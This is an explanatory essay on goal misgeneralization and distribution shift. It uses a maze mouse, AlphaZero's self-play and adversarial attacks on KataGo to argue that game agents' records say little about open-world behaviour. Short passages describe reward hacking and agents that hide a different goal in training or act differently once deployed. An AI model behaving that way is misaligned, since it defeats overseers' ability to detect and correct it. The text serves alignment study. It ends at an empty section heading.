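# Game-playing AI deployed in the game it trained on, and distribution shift in open worlds

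## Game agents, proxy goals and the argument from identical conditions

A game-playing AI agent is a program that chooses moves in a game, and the strongest ones learn by playing. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Experts had thought that level of play was at least ten years away (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). DeepMind's later program AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

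These agents mostly did what their designers wanted, which was to win by the rules. One objection is that this is weak evidence that AI agents in general will do what a reward was for if the reward is clear and they train for long enough. AlphaZero was trained on chess and then played chess. If it had learned some other goal that happened to require the same moves as winning, its record would look the same and nobody would have noticed. Outside the game, in situations that training never contained, the two goals might require different actions.

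### Reward, policy and self-play

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment (in chess, the position on the board), takes an action, then observes the next state and receives a number, the reward. Most reinforcement learning algorithms share this cycle, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy, usually a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In the notation of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), slightly simplified, the aim is to find the policy π with the highest V(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T], where each r is the reward at one step, the sum is the agent's return, and E is the average over all possible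 chance outcomes. Training uses the reward to determine how the network's values change. The result is a function from situations to actions, and a high return in training does not guarantee that this function steers towards what the reward measured.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) defines self-play as an agent playing against copies or past versions of itself. Its opponents therefore improve as it does. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure uses both to simulate many continuations, concentrating on the promising ones, and then picks the move, playing both sides. The rules score the finished game as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual result and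 its move probabilities come closer to those the search produced. This process uses no human games or human judgments of moves.

### A mouse, a maze and two goals

The difficulty is easiest to see in a task much smaller than chess, in which a simulated mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built a version of this task in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later formalised it in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Each layout of walls, mouse and cheese is a level. In training, the walls differ from level to level, so memorising a route doesn't help and the mouse has to become good at mazes in general, but the cheese is always in the top left corner.

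After enough training, the mouse runs straight to the cheese, even in new mazes. The intended goal, which is what the designers want the agent to achieve, is to reach the cheese. But the mouse's behaviour fits "reach the top left corner" just as well. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, a different goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training as the intended one. As long as the cheese is in that corner, every best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese, so more training on such levels will never penalise a mouse that ignores the cheese.

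If the cheese is in the middle of the maze instead, a mouse that heads for the corner gets nothing, unless the cheese lies on the only path there. A level where the mouse misses the cheese is a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the proxy goal gives a worse result by the intended goal. The size of the loss is the policy's regret, which is how far its expected return falls short of the best achievable. The regret is 1 for a mouse that waits in an empty corner when it could have had the cheese.

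Whether any of this becomes visible depends on which mazes the mouse meets in use. A distribution shift is a difference between how often situations occur in training and how often they occur in use. Training-deployment identity means that situations in use come from the same distribution as in training. Identity can hold even if no maze repeats, for example when the designers release the mouse into a million new mazes from the same generator, with the cheese always in the corner. The distribution can also shift without any new kind of maze. This happens if the cheese was outside the corner in one training maze in a thousand but is outside it in half the mazes in use.

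A distribution shift can also happen without anyone changing the environment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated woodcutter that kept learning as it worked, in a world where trees grow back more slowly the fewer of them are left. While the agent was bad at chopping, it nearly always had plenty of trees around it. Once it could chop well, it made trees scarce, a situation it had little experience of, and in most runs it kept chopping until none were left.

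Saying that the mouse "pursues the corner" need not be a claim about its inner life. On either of two definitions of a goal, it describes a pattern in where the mouse goes. Shah and colleagues call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. Behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once, and none of them requires an inner representation of the goal or a desire to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical definition, which compares how probable the agent's path would be under a system optimising some reward and under an unoptimised mechanism. They call the policy goal-directed when the first probability is larger.

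### Three ways to go wrong

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent acts competently in a new situation but towards a goal other than the intended one. For example, when the cheese is in the middle of an unfamiliar maze, the mouse goes to the empty corner without a wrong turn, perhaps passing within a square of the cheese, and stops there.

If the designers instead leave the cheese alone and turn the mouse's view of the maze upside down, the mouse walks into a wall and stays there. This is a competence failure, in which the agent, in a new situation, does not act effectively towards any goal. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure with a single agent in a three-dimensional world, where the task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order and a partner had always shown the way. When they flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. With its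 view intact and a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully around the obstacles, collecting repeated penalties and doing worse than a random agent would have.

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, can happen without any new situation. Suppose the designers want the mouse to find the cheese and stop, but their code gives a reward every time the mouse enters the cheese's square, and they forget to end the run. The mouse learns to step on and off that square forever. Because the designers defined the reward badly, it earns high reward in a way they did not want, even in the mazes it trained on. In the case of the mouse in the empty corner, by contrast, the reward was correct throughout.

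The line between a wrong goal and a missing skill is less clear than it looks in the maze example. Imagine a mouse so specialised in reaching corners that it could not find the middle even after a little extra training. Shah and colleagues would call that a failure of capability, because they require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, and they provisionally test this by checking whether brief tuning brings out the ability. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only goal-directed behaviour that earns low reward.

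The distinction still matters in practice. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. The remedies differ too. For an agent that plans, better predictions of what its actions will lead to should make incompetence rarer. But if the agent judges outcomes by the wrong standard, the same improvement can make matters worse, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. For example, an agent that wrongly aims for the empty corner would get there sooner.

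### The argument in five premises

Chess is a closed domain because its rules, possible moves and scoring are fixed and fully written down. In an open world, things can happen that violate the assumptions an agent was built or trained on. The argument from identical conditions concerns what we can infer about open worlds from success in closed domains.

1. Game agents have mostly done in use what their designers wanted.
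2. Their designers used them in the game they had trained on.
3. Where training and use coincide, behaviour that earned reward in training keeps earning it in use, whatever goal lies behind it.
4. So good behaviour in use does not show which goal an agent learned.
5. Open worlds contain situations, absent from training, that separate the intended goal from its proxies.

Therefore the record of game agents is poor evidence about how agents will behave in an open world.

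The conclusion is only that success like AlphaZero's is weak evidence that open-world agents will behave well. AlphaZero may still have learned exactly the intended goal, and open-world agents may turn out to be perfectly well behaved.

AlphaZero's matches are the obvious evidence for the claim that game agents have done what their designers wanted. In sets of 100 games, it won 28 and lost none against the chess program Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo, and beat an earlier DeepMind program at Go by 60 to 40. Enough examples of game agents that scored well by unwanted means would count against the claim, and Ngo and colleagues note that many agents with hand-written reward functions have learned to exploit flaws in them, including bugs in the training environment.

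Designers do seem to have used these agents in the game they had trained on. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, and the chess instance went on to play chess. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) observe in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* that the method usually assumes the environment will not change between training and test. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) makes the same point about reinforcement learning more widely, with Atari video games, chess and Go as its examples. However, the argument requires identical conditions in training and deployment, not just identical rules, and it would lose its basis if opponents in deployment regularly created positions that had hardly ever occurred in self-play.

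The third premise, that rewarded behaviour keeps earning reward, is almost a matter of arithmetic. The policy is fixed once training stops, and a fixed policy has the same average return over the same distribution of situations before and after release. The corner-seeking mouse therefore does as well in the released mazes as it did in training. The mouse that steps on and off the cheese square also keeps earning reward, so steady reward means satisfied designers only if the reward captured what they wanted. A policy that detected some slight difference between training and use, and changed its behaviour accordingly, would count against the premise. Ngo and colleagues expect this of future systems with misaligned long-term goals and enough knowledge of their own situation.

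Good behaviour is uninformative about an agent's goal when the competing goals predict the same behaviour. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the mouse learned "cheese" and that it learned "corner". Both hypotheses predict success in every maze with cheese in the corner, so after a thousand successes the odds are still even. The observer might instead favour one hypothesis from the start, and the successes wouldn't change those odds either. Langosco and colleagues, for example, expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, for reasons such as resting on simpler features or bringing reward more often along the way. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a more worrying pair of systems. One does what its designers intend, and the other has a different goal but is smart enough to know that showing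 it would bring a penalty. Both behave alike throughout training, so the same reasoning applies. The premise that good behaviour is uninformative about goals would weaken if other evidence could reveal them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explores one candidate, using an agent's training history together with its behaviour in training to predict what it will do elsewhere.

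Abdel Sadek and colleagues hold that covering the full range of situations an agent will face is becoming infeasible as reinforcement learning moves into complex, open-ended settings. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) lists some of what controlled training leaves out: interference from people and other agents, materials a robot's appendages cannot handle, and mechanical wear and tear. But novelty alone is not enough to support the fifth premise. A worn joint may slow a robot down without making any two goals call for different actions. The premise would be weakened if most of what is new in open worlds were of that kind, or if designers could include in training the situations where the goals do call for different actions.

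## What identical training and deployment guarantee

The third premise is that rewarded behaviour keeps earning reward while training and use are the same. This has a very short proof, provided the premise is about average reward. A slightly longer proof shows how quickly the guarantee can weaken as the conditions of use become less like those of training. The fourth premise, that good behaviour does not show which goal an agent learned, is less secure because it depends on how rare the situations are that would reveal the goal. The definitions needed for both premises come from Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

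### Levels, regret and the shift between them

The symbol θ denotes a level, such as one layout of the maze. Chess always starts from the same position, so describing it in these terms would require counting the opponent as part of the level. A level distribution Λ gives each level a probability, with Λ_train for training and Λ_use for use. A goal is a reward function, so "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" are two reward functions for the same maze.

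V(π; θ) is the average return of policy π in level θ, and V(π; Λ) is its average over levels drawn from Λ. In this notation, regret in a level is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), where the maximum runs over all policies π′.

Averaging this over Λ gives G(π; Λ). Suppose returns always lie between 0 and 1, so regret does too. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, cheese d steps away is worth γ^(d−1), where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, for example, cheese 20 steps away is worth about 0.83. The calculations below ignore discounting, so missing reachable cheese always gives a regret of 1.

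The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can do the best thing in every level, and G(π; Λ) equals the gap between π's average return and the highest average that any policy could reach. For an agent that cannot see which level it is in, G(π; Λ) can be larger than this gap. If the cheese is equally likely to be in either of two closed boxes and the mouse may open only one, always opening the left box is perfect in half the levels and worthless in the other half. No policy can get its average regret below 0.5 here, so a mouse with a regret of 0.5 is doing as well as any policy could.

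A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than C. Because one such policy is enough, a maze can count as distinguishing even if a mouse heading for the corner would run into the cheese on the way. Suppose the cheese lies on the only path to the corner. A run ends when the mouse takes the cheese, so no mouse can reach the corner, and every policy scores zero on the proxy goal. Sitting still therefore ties for best on the proxy goal but never gets the cheese, which makes the maze distinguishing. If walls cut the cheese off completely, the maze is non-distinguishing, because every policy scores zero on the intended goal.

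In a proxy-distinguishing shift, C-distinguishing levels have probability α in training and a higher probability β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. If training and deployment are identical, then α equals β, but the converse does not hold, because the mazes within each class could still change.

### The guarantee under identity, and how it fades

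Suppose training has produced a policy π within ε of optimal, meaning that V(π; Λ_train) is at least the best achievable average minus ε. If Λ_use is the same distribution as Λ_train, neither the policy's average nor the best achievable one changes, so the policy is within ε of optimal in use too. This proof doesn't depend on the policy's goal, so it applies equally to a mouse that seeks cheese, a mouse that seeks corners and a lookup table.

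For distributions that differ, the proof needs a measure of how much. Total variation distance, as *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) defines it, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no levels in common. The change in a policy's regret between training and use is

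G(π; Λ_use) − G(π; Λ_train) = Σ [Λ_use(θ) − Λ_train(θ)] · G(π; θ),

summed over all levels. Only levels that are more common in use than in training can push this sum up. In each of them regret is at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed the total extra probability that those levels have gained. That total is exactly the total variation distance, which gives

G(π; Λ_use) ≤ G(π; Λ_train) + TV(Λ_train, Λ_use).

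This is a standard result in domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one distribution and are used on another. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) treats bounds based on this distance as part of the field's foundation. If losses can run up to some number B instead of 1, the extra term becomes B times the distance, according to *Multi-source Domain Adaptation via Weighted Joint Distributions Optimal Transport* (2020). When looking up the bound, it helps to check how the distance is defined, because some authors leave out a factor of one half, which can make the bound useless. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where the distance without the half is about 1.24. A bound of 1.24 or more is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1, whereas the halved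 distance of 0.62 still provides some information.

In the maze example, we set α to 0.01, so one training maze in a hundred has its cheese away from the corner. We assume a corner-seeking mouse gets nothing in those mazes, and the mix of mazes within each class stays the same in deployment. The table compares four mice.

| What the mouse does | Regret in training (α = 0.01) | Regret in use, same distribution | Regret in use, β = 0.90 |
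|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese but gets stuck in 1% of mazes of either class | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Goes to the corner in a tenth of the distinguishing mazes, otherwise to the cheese | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

The total variation distance between α = 0.01 and β = 0.90 is 0.89. For the mouse that always goes to the corner, the bound is therefore 0.01 + 0.89 = 0.90, which equals its regret in deployment. A bound with a smaller term in place of the distance would not hold for every policy.

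The clumsy mouse and the corner-seeking mouse have the same regret in training, and also in deployment as long as the distribution stays the same. A designer who saw only average returns could not tell them apart. After the shift, the clumsy mouse does as well as before, while the corner-seeking mouse fails nine times in ten.

For most policies the bound is much too pessimistic, so a large distance means that failure is possible but not necessarily likely. Siry and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the bound allows errors to fall on any set of cases, including exactly those that become more common. Suppose all the walls were grey in training and are green in use. Every maze is then new, the distance is 1, and the bound is uninformative, although a mouse that ignores colour would do as well as before.

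A tighter bound holds when use contains only levels from training, in different proportions. In the example, no maze is more than 90 times as common in use as in training (0.90 divided by 0.01), so regret cannot grow more than 90-fold. For the mouse in the last row, this caps regret in use at 0.09, which is correct, while the bound based on distance allows 0.891. The general version from Siry and colleagues adds two terms. The first multiplies the training error by a factor like this 90, to cover cases that occur in both training and use. The second is the probability of cases missing from training, where one has to assume that the policy always fails. A good training record therefore limits failures only in situations that occurred in training, even if rarely.

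In practice, a designer can seldom measure the distance and calculate a guarantee from it. Siry and colleagues point out that the distance cannot be estimated efficiently from finite samples, because it depends on every possible event, including events too fine-grained for any sample to reveal. The bound is more useful for explaining what a game agent's good behaviour could depend on than for certifying a particular agent.

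### Theorem 1: a near-optimal policy can pursue the proxy

The corner-seeking mouse is an instance of a general result, Theorem 1 in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' paper. The theorem applies to any proxy-distinguishing shift with returns between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, some policy within ε of optimal in training is fully optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls short on the intended goal there by more than β times C.

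The proof constructs such a policy level by level, which is possible because the policy can observe which level it is in. In each distinguishing level, the policy follows a behaviour that is best for the proxy goal but loses more than C on the intended goal. Such a behaviour exists by the definition of a distinguishing level. In every other level, the policy follows any behaviour that is best for the proxy goal. In training, it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels have total probability α in training, so the policy's training regret is at most α, which is at most ε. In deployment, they have total probability β, so the policy loses more than βC on average. With α and ε both at 0.01, β at 0.90 and C at 0.99, the average loss in deployment is more than 0.891.

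The condition that α is at most ε compares how rare the situations are in which following the proxy lowers the score with how close training gets to an optimal policy. No real training run finds an exactly optimal policy. If the run stops within one per cent of optimal, and these situations make up one per cent of training or less, then a policy can ignore the intended goal in all of them and still score that well.

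Training to within 0.005 instead would exclude the mouse that always goes to the corner, whose regret is 0.01, but not a mouse that goes to the corner in half of the distinguishing mazes, whose regret is 0.005 in training and 0.45 after the shift. Better training gradually reduces how often a mouse can pursue the wrong goal, but only perfect training rules it out. If α is exactly 0, even perfect training doesn't, because the mouse that always goes to the corner then also has zero regret in training.

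The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy with the wrong goal exists. It does not show that training is likely to find it. The mouse that always goes to the cheese is also within ε of optimal, and so are countless mixtures and oddities, such as a mouse that goes to the corner only when the maze has an even number of walls. Which of them a training run produces depends on the network, the algorithm and the order of experience, none of which appears in the theorem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are explicit that they characterise possibility and do not model these tendencies. Their own training runs confirm that rarity alone doesn't settle the matter: with standard training, mice needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the cheese rather than the corner, but only about 1% in a maze where the proxy was a dish. (They also prove, in a Theorem 2, that training against the worst possible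 level distribution would close the gap.)

Other experiments also show that return can leave an agent's goal undetermined. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trained agents in mazes with only one object worth reaching, such as a red cross, so "go to red things" and "go to crosses" would have earned identical returns. When the agents were then put in mazes with two objects, shape tended to influence their choice more than colour. Training history also mattered. Some agents learned two target objects one after the other, and when the targets shared a colour or shape, reversing the order could significantly change the agent's final preference. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post that grew out of a summer-school discussion, is about whether there is a general rule, perhaps a built-in preference for simple goals.

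The argument about game agents requires only that a bad agent be possible, because a good record is weaker evidence if a bad agent would have produced much the same record. Showing that open-world agents will probably pursue the wrong goals would take much more than Theorem 1.

### How much a good record does reveal

The premise that good behaviour does not show which goal an agent learned is strictly true only when α is 0. If α is 0.01, a long enough record does distinguish between the goals. The corner-seeking mouse fails one maze in a hundred, so its probability of getting through 300 mazes without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. An observer who began with even odds between "cheese" and "corner", and then saw 300 successes in a row, should end up at roughly 20 to 1 in favour of cheese. If α were one in a million, a thousand successes would barely move the odds. The strength of the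 evidence depends on the number of observed runs multiplied by α, and when that product is well below 1, good behaviour is almost no evidence about the goal.

The scale of self-play weakens the sceptical argument somewhat. AlphaZero played an enormous number of games against itself, and any proxy goal that conflicted with winning in ordinary positions would have made it lose many of them. A chess agent that really aimed to capture as many pieces as possible, for example, would pass up checkmates to take pawns and so win less often. AlphaZero's record rules out such crude proxies. The remaining candidates are proxies that conflict with winning only in positions that self-play hardly ever reached, and the record doesn't show how many of these there are.

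Designers could detect a learned proxy faster by testing only in levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. A single such maze would show that the mouse heads for the corner rather than the cheese. But designers must first know or guess which proxy to test for. For example, moving the cheese is an obvious test only if they have noticed that it is always in the corner.

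### Rare levels and finite samples

The comparison so far has been between distributions, but an agent experiences only a finite number of runs drawn from one. Two samples from the same distribution can differ in an important way if one is far larger.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the arithmetic for safety tests, and it applies to training as well. If a kind of level has probability p, the chance that it is absent from m runs and then turns up at least once in N later runs is

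(1 − p)^m × [1 − (1 − p)^N].

If a level occurs once in a million runs and an agent trains for a million runs, the chance that it never meets the level in training is about 0.37. Over 100 million runs in use, users will almost certainly meet the level, about 100 times on average. This gap arises even though training and deployment draw from the same distribution. Training for ten million runs would cut the chance of never meeting the level to about 0.00005, but the agent would still meet it only about ten times, and ten runs in ten million have very little influence on what a network learns.

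The guarantee still holds in these cases because it concerns only average regret. Failing completely in a one-in-a-million level adds just 0.000001 to that average. Even a million fresh test runs of a fixed policy would estimate its average return only to within about 0.001, which is a thousand times too coarse to detect the failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make the same point about chatbots, which may be tested on hundreds or thousands of questions and then face billions of real ones. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small probability of complying, which varies from question to question. As a partial remedy, they measure the highest probabilities in a small test set and extend the trend to forecast the highest probability in a much larger one. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk of misuse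 across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

This works only if the worst cases continue a trend that is visible in the ordinary ones. Schwarzer and Niekum built a grid world to break that condition. An agent had to reach a goal square, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, while the rest had none. A test set of 96 layouts contained 0.15 trap layouts on average, and a set of 1,920, standing in for real use, contained about three. By the formula above, there was about a four in five chance that the test set would miss the traps and the larger set would include them. Special training made the forecasts' squared error 14 times smaller, but it needed samples large enough to include the trap layouts. They argue that if performance on common inputs carries little information about performance on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common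 ones can succeed. The corner-seeking mouse is an extreme case, because its regret is exactly 0 in every maze with the cheese in the corner and so shows no trend to extend.

A rare failure matters more when it does more harm, and an average can hide that too. Every lost game of chess counts the same, so an agent that loses one game in a million is still a superb chess player. Jones and colleagues are concerned with risks where a single failure can be catastrophic. If the training reward reflects the true harm of a catastrophe, the average does too. A one-in-a-million event that is a million times as harmful as an ordinary failure adds as much to the average loss as an ordinary failure every time. But if the reward counts the catastrophe as one more ordinary failure, or if training happened not to include it, the average looks excellent.

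Small differences between training and deployment can also matter a lot when the possible losses are large. If losses can reach a million, the bound allows a total variation distance of only 0.00001 to add as much as 10 to the average loss. Schwarzer and Niekum similarly prove that however close two distributions are by two common measures of distance, their expected worst cases can differ by any amount once the number of uses is large enough.

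Every game of chess counts equally, so an agent that misplays a position that comes up by chance once in a million games will lose very few games because of it. It could lose far more against an opponent who has found the position and can steer every game towards it.

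## Whether the same game means the same situations

A chess opponent can steer every game towards a position the agent plays badly without breaking the rules. The premise that designers used their agents in the game the agents had trained on could therefore mean that the rules were the same, that the rules and opponents were the same, or that each position also came up about as often as in training. Only the third is training-deployment identity, which the guarantee about average regret requires.

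AlphaZero's matches already differed from its training. It trained only against itself, but its chess and shogi matches were against Stockfish and Elmo, which evaluate positions by very different methods. Silver and colleagues also started 100-game matches against Stockfish from each of the 12 openings most popular with people, and AlphaZero won these convincingly too. AlphaZero also searched much more in matches. It ran 800 simulations per move in training, but in the chess matches it had a minute per move, enough for about 4.8 million positions. It still played well despite these changes, which counts somewhat against the idea that it played well only because nothing had changed. Knowing how AlphaZero picks a move helps explain how a less favorable change might make it fail.

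### How AlphaZero picks a move and learns from it

AlphaZero's search, known as Monte Carlo tree search, relies on the network's move probabilities and on v, its estimate of the result. It builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating three steps:

1. From the current position, the search follows the tree downwards. At each position s it takes the move a with the highest score, which Tamassia and Böhmer write in essence as Q(s,a) + C · P(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)). Q is the average value found so far after that move, and P is the network's probability for it. N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the move, and C is a constant.
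2. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and takes v from the network. If the game is over there, it takes the actual result from the rules.
3. It uses this value to update the averages of all the moves that led there.

Suppose C is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. The network gave a knight move a probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it 90 times, with an average value of 0.10. The network gave a rook move a probability of 0.1, and the search has tried it 10 times, with an average of 0.30. Their scores are about 0.17 and 0.39, so the search tries the rook move next, although the network gave the knight move a higher probability. A sacrifice that the network gave a probability of 0.001, and that the search has never tried, scores only 0.01 if its average counts as 0. The search won't try it while another move scores higher,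 even if the sacrifice wins by force.

In training, AlphaZero then draws its move at random, in proportion to how often the search tried each one. In matches it takes the most-tried move. Once a training game has ended with result z, the training process adjusts the network's values w to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a) + c‖w‖²

for positions from that game. The first two terms pull v towards z and the network's move probabilities p towards q, the share of the search that went to each move. The last keeps the values in w small. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better targets. AlphaZero went through this cycle for 44 million games of chess.

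The search uses the exact rules to exclude illegal moves, work out the position after each legal one, recognise the end of a game and score it. But the win condition only applies when a simulated line reaches the end of the game. Few lines do in the middle of a game, so the search relies mostly on v, the network's learned estimate of a position's value. An agent with a perfect definition of winning can still head for a lost position if the network assigns that position a high value.

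### What self-play could guarantee

Self-play produces varied games. The opponent keeps improving, so a trick that works against one version tends to stop working once a later version learns to counter it. Random noise in the search and random choice of moves also keep the games from repeating. AlphaZero discovered 12 popular human openings through self-play.

In the best case, this process would end in an equilibrium strategy. Let u(π, σ) be the average score of policy π against opponent σ. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is

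V* = max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ).

A policy that attains this maximum scores at least V* against every possible opponent. If the players take each colour equally often, V* is 0, so such a policy at least breaks even on average, even against someone who has studied it. It would then not matter whether the opponents in use were the same as in training.

A policy's exploitability is how far it falls short of V* against its worst possible opponent. Calculating it exactly requires going through the whole game tree, which is infeasible in a large game. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) therefore trained an opponent to do as well as possible against one fixed agent. The opponent's result gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

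Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but real training runs have no such guarantee. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so an agent encounters almost none of them in training. Self-play can also cycle through strategies that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Because the same network plays both sides, it may be unable to exploit its own errors.

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) measured the gap between strong and perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, two games that a computer can solve exactly. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top left square loses. The researchers trained AlphaZero-style agents and compared their moves in self-play with those of an exact solver. All 60 Connect Four games contained at least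 one error, as did all 60 games on each of two rectangular Chomp boards.

The Connect Four agent chose a best move 79% of the time in its own games, but only 59% of the time in 56 positions reached by random play. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of the moves counted as errors may still have led to a win. Kong and colleagues also found 814 Connect Four positions in which the player to move would lose against perfect play. In 117 of them, that player won because the opponent failed to take advantage. When this happens in training, the network learns from a lost position labelled as a win.

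A variant of the Chomp agent trained with extra hints from the solver shows the effect of changing only the positions. On a 10-by-11 board, it played 60 perfect games out of 60. When it was given 35 positions reached by random moves, it chose correctly in 29. Someone who watched only its own games would have seen no sign of this weakness. The agents and games were small, and Kong and colleagues warn against generalising from them, so the errors are weak evidence of how often AlphaZero itself blunders.

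Standard AlphaZero starts every self-play game from the opening position, and its games often end before they reach positions deep in the tree. *Go-Exploit*, a version of AlphaZero, addresses this by starting self-play games from many different positions. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) reports that Go-Exploit's value estimates were more accurate than standard AlphaZero's in Connect Four and in Go on a small board.

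### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Nobody can compute perfect play in full-sized Go, but researchers can train an opponent to look for mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained one against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The adversary learned in the same way, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, without access to the network's weights. The adversary started from random play and faced progressively stronger versions of KataGo. It could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

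The first adversary exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed too. The scattered stones cancelled KataGo's points in that area under the computer scoring rules it had trained with. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Human players would usually agree that such stones were dead and remove them before counting, so one could describe KataGo as pursuing a proxy goal of being ahead by the human count. It's just as plausible that the network had not learned how the rules score such unusual boards. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

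Repeating the attack against this patched version produced a very different adversary. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. With search at 4,096 visits, or simulated continuations, per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At that setting, the adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against the original KataGo and 1,007 of 1,052 against the patched one.

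If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, KataGo's average score in those 1,000 games was −0.946. An equilibrium strategy would have scored at least 0, so KataGo's exploitability at this setting is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents therefore did not predict how it would perform against this adversary.

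A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, learned the trick and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert won even after giving the bot an enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start. Others have used the same trick against several other Go programs. Timbers and colleagues' method won 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero that played without search, and 65% when the replica searched with 800 visits.

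In these games the rules stayed the same, but a new opponent led KataGo into positions that were probably very rare in self-play. KataGo's training did include some variety, since according to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), it could start games after a few random moves chosen by its own network, or from slightly altered positions from its earlier games. But these starting positions still came from KataGo's own play, so they were unlikely to include many situations that it avoided.

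Losing the ring looks like a competence failure. Goal misgeneralization would require KataGo to have skilfully pursued some other goal in these games, and there is no obvious candidate. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often one move before the capture. The estimate was badly wrong, but it changed when the facts became clear. A corner-seeking mouse, by contrast, would walk past the cheese. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions the KataGo attacks alongside a similar gap in skill in another very strong program, ELF OpenGo, which often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn.

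If an agent avoids a move once its search has shown that the move loses, it was mistaken about how to win, but if it plays the move anyway, it may have a different goal. This test is more useful than treating v as the goal. KataGo's search favours positions with a high v, which is a proxy for winning, so one could argue that the adversary found positions where pursuing the proxy no longer leads to a win. But every misjudgement by a value network would then count as a wrong goal, and the distinction between wrong goals and mistakes would lose its use.

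### Whether retraining closed the gap

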